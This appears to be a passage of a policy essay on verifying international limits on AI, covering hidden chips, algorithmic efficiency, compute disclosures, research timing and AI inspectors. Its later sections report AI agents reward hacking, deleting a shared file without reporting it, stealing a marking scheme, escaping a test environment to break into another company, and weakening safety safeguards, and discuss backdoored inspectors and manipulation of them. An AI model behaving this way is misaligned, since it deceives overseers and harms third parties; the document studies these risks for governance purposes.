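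In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project reaches superintelligence around 2044, although the leading companies were only about a year away when the deal began in 2030. The project takes so long because it is short of chips. China hides the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. The world had about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them were used for AI research. The secret project therefore has 1/200 of the computing power that researchers had before the deal.

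A toy model gives a similar answer. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips. A project with 1/200 of the chips would then need about 14 years to do one year's work. But 500,000 chips are only 0.25% of 200 million. If the state hid the full 1.5%, or 3 million chips, it would have 1/33 of the original research computing and need less than six years. The paper's model is far more detailed, but the toy version shows how much the promised decade could depend on the number of hidden chips.

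The authors estimate, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States clear evidence. Smuggling partly tests how well outsiders can count chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a more than fivefold range. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and is already more than the secret project has in the scenario.

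Those chips would be a much smaller share of the world's stock by 2029, and they will wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says most such chips probably break after about five years, in which case a secret project would need a steady supply of replacements. Spies might also find the project. The scenario gives such a project about a 10% chance of developing AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being noticed.

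They estimate about a 50% chance that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens by then. By their estimates, politics threatens the deal far more than hidden chips do. A collapse could be very dangerous because Plan A keeps adding data centres throughout the 2030s, so the rivals would start racing again with far more computing power than they had when they signed.

The same commenter would prevent this by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and ASML's most advanced machines. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. MIRI also thinks rebuilding could take a decade or more, but its draft lets the industry survive so that people can keep using current AI. The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips might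 bring a much larger advantage in a world without data centres than in one full of them.

### Algorithms that need fewer chips

Both plans become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, as they have recently, the technical body in MIRI's treaty would have to cut its limit of 16 chips by two-thirds annually to keep the same control over capability. A single H100 would exceed the limit after three years. Most home computers would exceed it after five, since an H100 is about three to ten times as powerful as they are. The treaty starts with a wide safety margin, because 16 chips are far too few to train a frontier model today, but at that rate the margin would not last for decades.

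Progress can also come suddenly. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might need far fewer chips, and MIRI concedes that its agreement would not be robust to such a method.

Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms and raise the ceiling on AI capabilities mainly by adding chips, because a secret project can copy an algorithm more easily than a data centre. But it also requires laboratories to publish their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods and help make AI safer. One commenter objects that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. They would give advanced knowledge only to researchers with security clearances and punish leaks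 as serious crimes.

The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though it was open to stricter rules if governments could reduce the harm. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would leave the American and Chinese governments with the dangerous algorithm, which each could then use without the other's knowledge. This is a strong objection to secrecy in an agreement built on mutual distrust, but it doesn't make publication safe.

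It is also unclear how far regulators could slow research. The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new dataset. Regulators abroad take months to agree that the dataset has made the company's model more capable, and by then other companies have copied the dataset. The commenter doubts that regulation could do more than halve the speed of progress. If algorithmic progress ran at half speed, the 16-chip limit would fall below a single H100 after about five years instead of three. According to another comment, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation and that publication alone would not be enough.

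A ceiling also removes an advantage that careful developers normally have. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that cheaper training lets more people reach a given capability, but also lets those with the most computing power go further, so they may stay ahead. Under a fixed ceiling, developers who obey the rules cannot use their larger data centres to go further. A secret project gets steadily closer to them, and once it passes the ceiling, it has the world's strongest AI.

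A cheater might also avoid large training runs. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that developers can improve a model's performance by using more computation each time it answers, which could undermine rules based on training. Developers may also be able to train a model on its own best answers and repeat the process. MIRI's separate limit on further training addresses this repeated training better than it addresses the extra computation per answer. To detect the latter, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models.

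Unmonitored factories would be the hardest problem to contain. Plan A depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips, but it also gives the world an enormous number of AIs that are expert engineers. These AIs might help a state to build a secret plant, or find a way of making chips that inspectors do not recognise. The plan would confine AI-assisted industrial growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so inspectors would have to watch much of the fastest-growing part of the economy as well as data centres. According to the plan's outline, no agreement between distrustful states can work once a dangerous AI needs no more hardware than a university laboratory has.

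### Would rivals accept the bargain?

Plan A describes how the two governments would detect violations in much more detail than how they would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an episode in which a Chinese company learns how to make AI pick up new skills on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other, and eventually agree on a ban. The critique argues that an agreement normally narrows what the parties have to fight over, but this one only keeps them well informed while they fight.

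The stakes would be high because each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own as a result. The scenario presents this as a deterrent similar to nuclear weapons. According to the critique, radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but no comparable signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as its economy depending on them less than its rival's does.

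One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, open research and a mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present race. That may be true, but a government still wouldn't know what it would be signing.

The United States and China might also never agree to the bargain. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Better monitoring can show each side what the other is doing, but it can't resolve a disagreement over how to share power.

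Surveillance is another concern. If most of the economy runs on AI, equipment that lets governments inspect what AI systems do could also let them watch nearly everyone. The critique notes that Plan A reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer use with a guarantee that companies store nothing. The author replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use, and that other paths to advanced AI would bring worse surveillance. MIRI similarly defends its treaty by arguing that a race would give more power to fewer people.

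### Counting what companies do with their chips

One country could take a smaller step on its own by requiring the audited reports on computing that Dean and Larsen's plan begins with. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs this information, even one that restricts something other than computing.

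If a law required a company to wait before using a new model internally, an auditor would need to know that none of the company's computers were already running it. Lifland wants to slow research as well as large training runs. If companies kept improving their algorithms while a training run was on hold, capability could jump when regulators allowed the run, and rivals might steal the unused improvements in the meantime.

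In Dean and Larsen's example of how the accounts might work, a company uses about two-thirds of its computing to make AI more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to a fifth, and most of the rest goes to customers. The company would publish figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless.

Companies could cheat by relabelling capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That would leave no room for safety research, so they propose exceptions but would rather count too much than too little.

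Dean and Larsen expect their added measures to hold the error to about 6% under pressure. If this means 6% of all the company's computing, a firm that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it reported. That accuracy would probably be enough to show whether a company had slowed down substantially. It would be a poor standard for Plan A, where a 6% error would leave 12 million of 200 million chips hidden, four times as many as the hidden 1.5%. International inspectors would need the stricter monitoring of data centres described in the previous section.

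Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare Plan A or a full shutdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simpler measure, a temporary pause in improving frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models.

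A pause may have to come first internationally as well. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, observes that the technical tools are not ready. States that signed a treaty today would probably have to close data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, then reopen the sites as better monitoring became available. Closing the sites first has one security advantage, since inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can check what its chips are computing.

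### Where governments stand

No government has adopted either plan. MIRI says the political will for its treaty does not exist and proposes starting with information-sharing, direct lines between officials and joint tests of verification. When Plan A came out, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a difficult setting for it in Washington, including a gridlocked Congress.

The American government still publicly opposes strict rules. In November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). China has been more willing to propose new institutions. In July 2025 it called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, but its proposal emphasised sharing technology and coordinating rules. Neither government has offered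 to let the other inspect its data centres.

Britain is seeking a looser international agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could give states some practice in verification, but these aims fall well short of a cap on training or a register of chips.

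### Futility accepted, then postponed

Both plans accept that today's checks would probably fail against a superintelligence. They are meant to keep the checks from ever facing one, which changes how much force each of the appendix's premises has.

| Premise in the appendix | Under MIRI's treaty | Under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks become larger and more common | Much weaker if AI stops before it reaches expert level | Still strong, because expert-level AI is plentiful |
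| Hardware is slow to replace | Weaker, because there may be decades to replace it | Weaker, with about ten years |
| Trusted cryptography may break | Weaker, though current models can still find flaws | Still strong |
| Someone finds a new way to make chips | Weaker, because the treaty restricts the research | Possibly stronger, because AI engineers are plentiful |
| The verifier's AI may be misaligned | Weaker, because people and current AI do most of the checking | Still strong, because AIs guard other AIs |
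| Decades of progress fall within months | Does not apply while the treaty holds | Does not apply while the ceiling holds |

The delay is valuable mainly because it lets designers describe the AI their equipment must withstand. If "futile" means that nobody can specify the task today, a ceiling on AI supplies part of the missing specification. Engineers could test their equipment against the strongest permitted AI, and ten years would be long enough to replace a generation of chips at least once. NIST's cryptographers had a similar advantage because they could use physics to estimate roughly how many operations a quantum computer could perform. But unlike a physical limit, a ceiling on AI lasts only as long as inspectors can enforce it. If a secret project exceeded the ceiling, everyone else would keep testing against a weaker AI than the one their equipment had to withstand.

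Governments would also have to decide when to lift the limits. MIRI suggests waiting for a science of alignment with years of success, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a cautious project that the whole world can monitor. Under Plan A, expert-level AIs would do most of the research, and the most dangerous decisions would then go to AIs that people have learned to trust. In either case, inspectors would have to confirm that an AI does not aim to defeat them, rather than that it is too weak to do so. Nobody yet has a reliable test for this, and under Plan A the AIs being tested would help develop one.

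## Starting now or waiting for help from better AI

Plan A would have expert-level AIs do most of the research on making stronger AI safe. Governments could also give them the hardest part of verification. People would design checks against present-day states and leave checks against superintelligence to these AIs, which would know far more about it. If such AIs are only a few years away, trying to design checks against superintelligence now may be wasted effort, even if it is possible.

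### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do work that protects humanity from extinction and similar disasters. His main argument for delay is that the further off a threat is, the less anyone can tell about its form or how to counter it, which he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who starts too soon may spend ten years on the wrong danger, or on a problem that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. The problem is severe for an engineer who tries today to build an enclosure that no superintelligence can open, because nobody knows what tools the enclosure must resist.

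Waiting may also make the labour better and cheaper, as the AI-assisted attack on HAWK suggests.

In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, examined a broader argument for delay. According to this argument, people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, paying people to search by hand today has limited value.

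The argument doesn't apply well to verification, because it treats humanity as a single owner of a single superintelligence. States need verification because they don't share an adviser they all trust. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed the Chinese government would be aligned from that government's point of view, but the US government could hardly rely on it to design the inspections.

### The case for starting

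MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves reject the sweeping argument for waiting. Some problems arrive before any AI can solve them, and some opportunities disappear early. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much.

One of their examples is a bargain that rivals can strike only while neither knows who will win. China and the United States might agree today that whoever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits, because a government values a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. The same probably applies to inspections. A government that may end up behind will accept inspectors in its own data centres to get access to its rival's, but it has much less reason to do so once it knows it is ahead.

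Early work can also make help from AI arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting specialised data and writing precise questions that AI systems can take up as soon as they are capable enough. They think gaining even a few months could be enormously useful when progress is very fast. In the case of HAWK, people had already worked out what kind of symmetry would weaken it, which helped a model later find one.

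Ord gave several reasons for early work. People heading in the wrong direction lose less if they change course early. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. He thought it plausible that work of this general kind is worth ten times as much done early as done later, which would make it a far better use of time now than specific research.

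He also mentions serial depth, meaning that some projects have stages that must happen in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord is least certain of this factor, since the business examples he knows of involve delays of a couple of years at most. Verification can involve longer delays, both for replacing chips and for preparing institutions, as the test ban showed.

Ord was also writing when the danger looked remote. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he recommended starting with general preparation and moving towards specialist work as the danger approached. Twelve of those years have passed, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should now have shifted a long way towards specialist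 work. But superintelligence is still not much easier to describe, so his argument from nearsightedness has weakened less than you would expect from the passage of time alone.

### An illustration with five researchers

In an example with invented numbers, five researchers want to design and install a new check. The design needs 20 person-years of thinking, and the building and negotiation take three years. From year two onwards, AI makes the thinking five times faster but doesn't speed up the rest.

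If the team starts now, it completes 10 person-years of thinking in the first two years. It then does the remaining 10 at 25 person-years a year, which takes 0.4 years, so it finishes the thinking at year 2.4. If the team waits until year two, it does all 20 person-years at the faster rate and finishes the thinking at year 2.8. Starting two years earlier therefore finishes the thinking only about five months sooner.

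The building may matter much more. If it can run alongside the thinking, a team that starts now finishes in year 3, and a team that waits finishes in year 5. If the building has to follow the thinking, the team that starts now finishes in year 5.4, and the team that waits finishes in year 5.8.

| Assumption | Start now | Wait until year 2 | Years gained by starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building runs alongside the thinking | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
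| Building follows the thinking | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Building follows, and AI makes thinking 50 times faster | 5.04 | 5.08 | 0.04 |
| Building runs alongside, and AI makes both five times faster | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Building runs alongside, but the early team builds the wrong thing | 5.4 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

The two-year gain comes entirely from work that AI cannot speed up. If AI helpers think 50 times faster than people, starting the thinking two years early saves only about two weeks, but starting slow building work two years early still saves two years. If AI also speeds up the building, most of that gain disappears.

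The team that starts now also spends more human effort on the thinking, 12 person-years compared with four for the team that waits. If the building has to come after the thinking, the early team finishes only five months sooner, and its researchers might have done something more useful with the eight extra person-years.

The team that waits finishes first if the early team builds the wrong thing. In the last row of the table, the early team discovers its mistake when the thinking ends at year 2.4 and has to build again for three years, while the team that waited gets it right. If the early team has a probability p of making this mistake, its expected finish is year 3 + 2.4p, which is later than year 5 only if p is above 83%. But undoing a mistake might take an extra year, because technicians have to remove equipment and diplomats have to reopen an agreement. The expected finish then becomes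 year 3 + 3.4p, and starting early is slower on average if p is above 59%. For a device meant to resist unknown attacks by a superintelligence, a 59% chance of error doesn't seem implausibly high.

### How much research AI can already do

The example assumes that useful help arrives on time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), which measured how much the company's own work is sped up by coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps).

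According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the share of tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

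The agents' success also depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The first result looks encouraging for verification, which involves a lot of monitoring, though a disguised training run is harder to notice than one that goes wrong by accident.

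These rates are still far too low to leave a whole design to AI. If a small part of a design consists of ten tasks of four to eight hours each, and an agent has a 35% chance of succeeding at each one, its chance of completing all ten without help is about one in 36,000. That assumes nobody corrects a failure along the way, so it is a poor guide to how agents perform when they work with people. But it does show how agents can be very useful and still be unable to do the whole design alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reports that early evidence from a new test by the research group Epoch AI suggests AI cannot yet do so.

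AI labour isn't especially cheap yet either. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, five researchers would use $3 million worth over 250 working days. Researchers evidently think the agents are worth the money, since the median researcher surveyed about a hypothetical trade would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep them.

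AI is already doing some of the work that verification needs, such as finding bugs in Lean and helping to prove that small pieces of Linux are correct. It is also speeding up OpenAI's own work, but the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is not persuaded that it can leave safety until later. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he responded to the acceleration by calling for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

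### Helpers that cheat

An AI helper can also appear to finish a task without doing it. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the AI scores well without achieving the task's purpose. A team that asked such a helper to design a seal might get one that passes all the team's tests but still opens easily.

Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, began publishing a comparison of cheating rates in December 2026. It gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, had the highest rate, 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of cheating in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams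 shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and ended the task without reporting this.

If the lowest rate carried over to verification research, a project of 1,000 tasks would contain about eight instances of cheating, and reviewers might find them all. But the rate depends on the task as well as the model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early set of programming tasks. It tried elaborate ways to steal the marking scheme from the testing software. Designing a check against superintelligence is unlike any task in either test, so nobody knows what the rate would be.

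Scher and Thiergart fear that a misaligned AI guarding a verification regime might deliberately sabotage it, which is different from taking shortcuts. But the two may be connected. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The article also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

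Another incident came closer to the danger described in the appendix. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two of the company's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A verification regime that relied on their work would have been left with weaker safeguards, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

Testing an AI helper can be risky too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. States that want to test an AI helper before relying on it would therefore have to isolate the test from the outside world.

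### An AI inspector that both sides accept

Despite these problems, an AI inspector might be able to read a rival's research notes and then forget them, which no human inspector can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, produce only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Scher and Thiergart propose something similar for verification, a "mutually trusted AI system" that would test another state's models. They think such a system could check complicated properties without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

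An inspection might work like this:

1. The two states agree on a model, its instructions and a short list of permitted answers. They record a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. They load the model onto computers in a room that both sides guard, and confirm that the fingerprint matches.
3. The inspected state feeds in its code, records or research notes.
4. The model gives one of the permitted answers, such as "no violation found" or "people should investigate item 12".
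5. Both sides watch as technicians erase the computers' memory.

The fingerprint shows that the model in the room is the one the states agreed on, but not that they were right to agree on it. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to approve anything that contains a secret phrase. Testers are very unlikely to find such a phrase by trial and error, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word phrases. Each side would therefore want to examine how the other made the model, including its training data, or to train it jointly from the start.

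The states could instead use two inspectors, one from each side, and accept a clean result only if both agree. This resembles Cankaya's sealed room, where each party brings its own computers. A secret phrase known to one side would fool only that side's inspector. But either state could build an inspector that reports violations whenever a dispute would suit that state, so people would have to settle disagreements between the inspectors.

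Competence is easier to test. Examiners can hide violations in sample records and count how many the model finds. As with Cankaya's audits, if the model misses none in 3,000 samples, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand violations of that kind. The result doesn't cover kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant, and it means little if the model can tell an examination from a real inspection.

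The inspected state also writes much of what the inspector reads, and could include text designed to manipulate it. Gray Swan ran a public contest in November in which people tried to make 24 models break their rules. The most resistant, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke them in 0.3% of attempts, and the least resistant in 11.4%. If attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts at the 0.3% rate would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A state with its own copy of the inspector could make those attempts in private, then use the one that worked. Withholding the copy would prevent this, but no state is likely to show its secrets to a model it has not been able to examine.

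An AI inspector's loyalty is the hardest thing to verify. Scher and Thiergart list four arguments a developer can make that an AI system is safe. The system may be too weak to cause a catastrophe, controls may stop it from causing one, it may be trustworthy, or trustworthy AI advisers may vouch for it. States could probably accept a present-day inspector on the first two grounds, because it is too weak to plot against both sides and it sits in a guarded room where it can give only a few answers.

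A much more capable inspector would have to qualify on the third ground, and nobody knows how to establish that it does. The fourth only passes the problem on to the advisers. Verification most needs help noticing what a superintelligence has hidden, but an inspector strong enough to do that may be too strong for anyone to check. The two states may therefore be able to trust only inspectors that are too weak for the task.

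### When to attempt a design against superintelligence

Governments could agree on conditions under which engineers would begin serious work on checks against a superintelligent opponent, rather than choose a starting date in advance.

One possible condition for starting is that *somebody can specify the opponent's powers*. NIST did this for quantum computers, and a ceiling on AI capability would do something similar while it held. A check that relies only on the speed of light already meets this condition. For most other checks, engineers would have to rely on measurements of the strongest AI. Those may come too late, because a rival might have a better model by the time testers had described one well enough to design against it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also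 becoming harder to measure.

Governments could also wait until *people can check what the helpers produce*. Engineers could then use designs from an AI they don't trust, as mathematicians already use proofs that a small program has checked. But only part of a design can be checked this way, because a proof can't settle whether a specification is right or how metal behaves. Rivals may also disagree about whether a defence works. In a list of open research questions behind the *Plan A* scenario, Larsen (2026) says that the two governments could stay paused until they were confident that nobody could steal an AI model's weights. He concedes that the plan depends partly on the governments eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Attackers may also get equally good helpers at the same time, and they can test an attack by trying it.

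A third possibility is to start now on any component that would take longer to prepare than the warning of superintelligence is likely to last. If a new chip takes four years to install and governments expect two years' warning, they should already have begun. Policy can lengthen the warning. Larsen's team estimates that cutting the computing available for AI research to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower (with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8), so one year of warning would become about six.

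Nobody knows how long the warning will be. OpenAI has again proposed that AI laboratories publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. This would help, but the companies would be measuring themselves, and a secret project would publish nothing. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined efforts around this uncertainty instead of picking a date.

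As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance that the warning will be too short to build a certain device, and a 10% chance that a device designed today would work against a superintelligence. Building it early then makes the decisive difference in 3% of cases. If the device costs $10 billion, it is worth building to prevent a loss of more than about $333 billion. A major war or almost any catastrophe involving superintelligence could easily cost more than that, so the same calculation would justify a device with a far smaller chance of working. A government that applied this test to each proposal separately would fund nearly all of them, so it would have to compare the proposals and fund those most likely to work.
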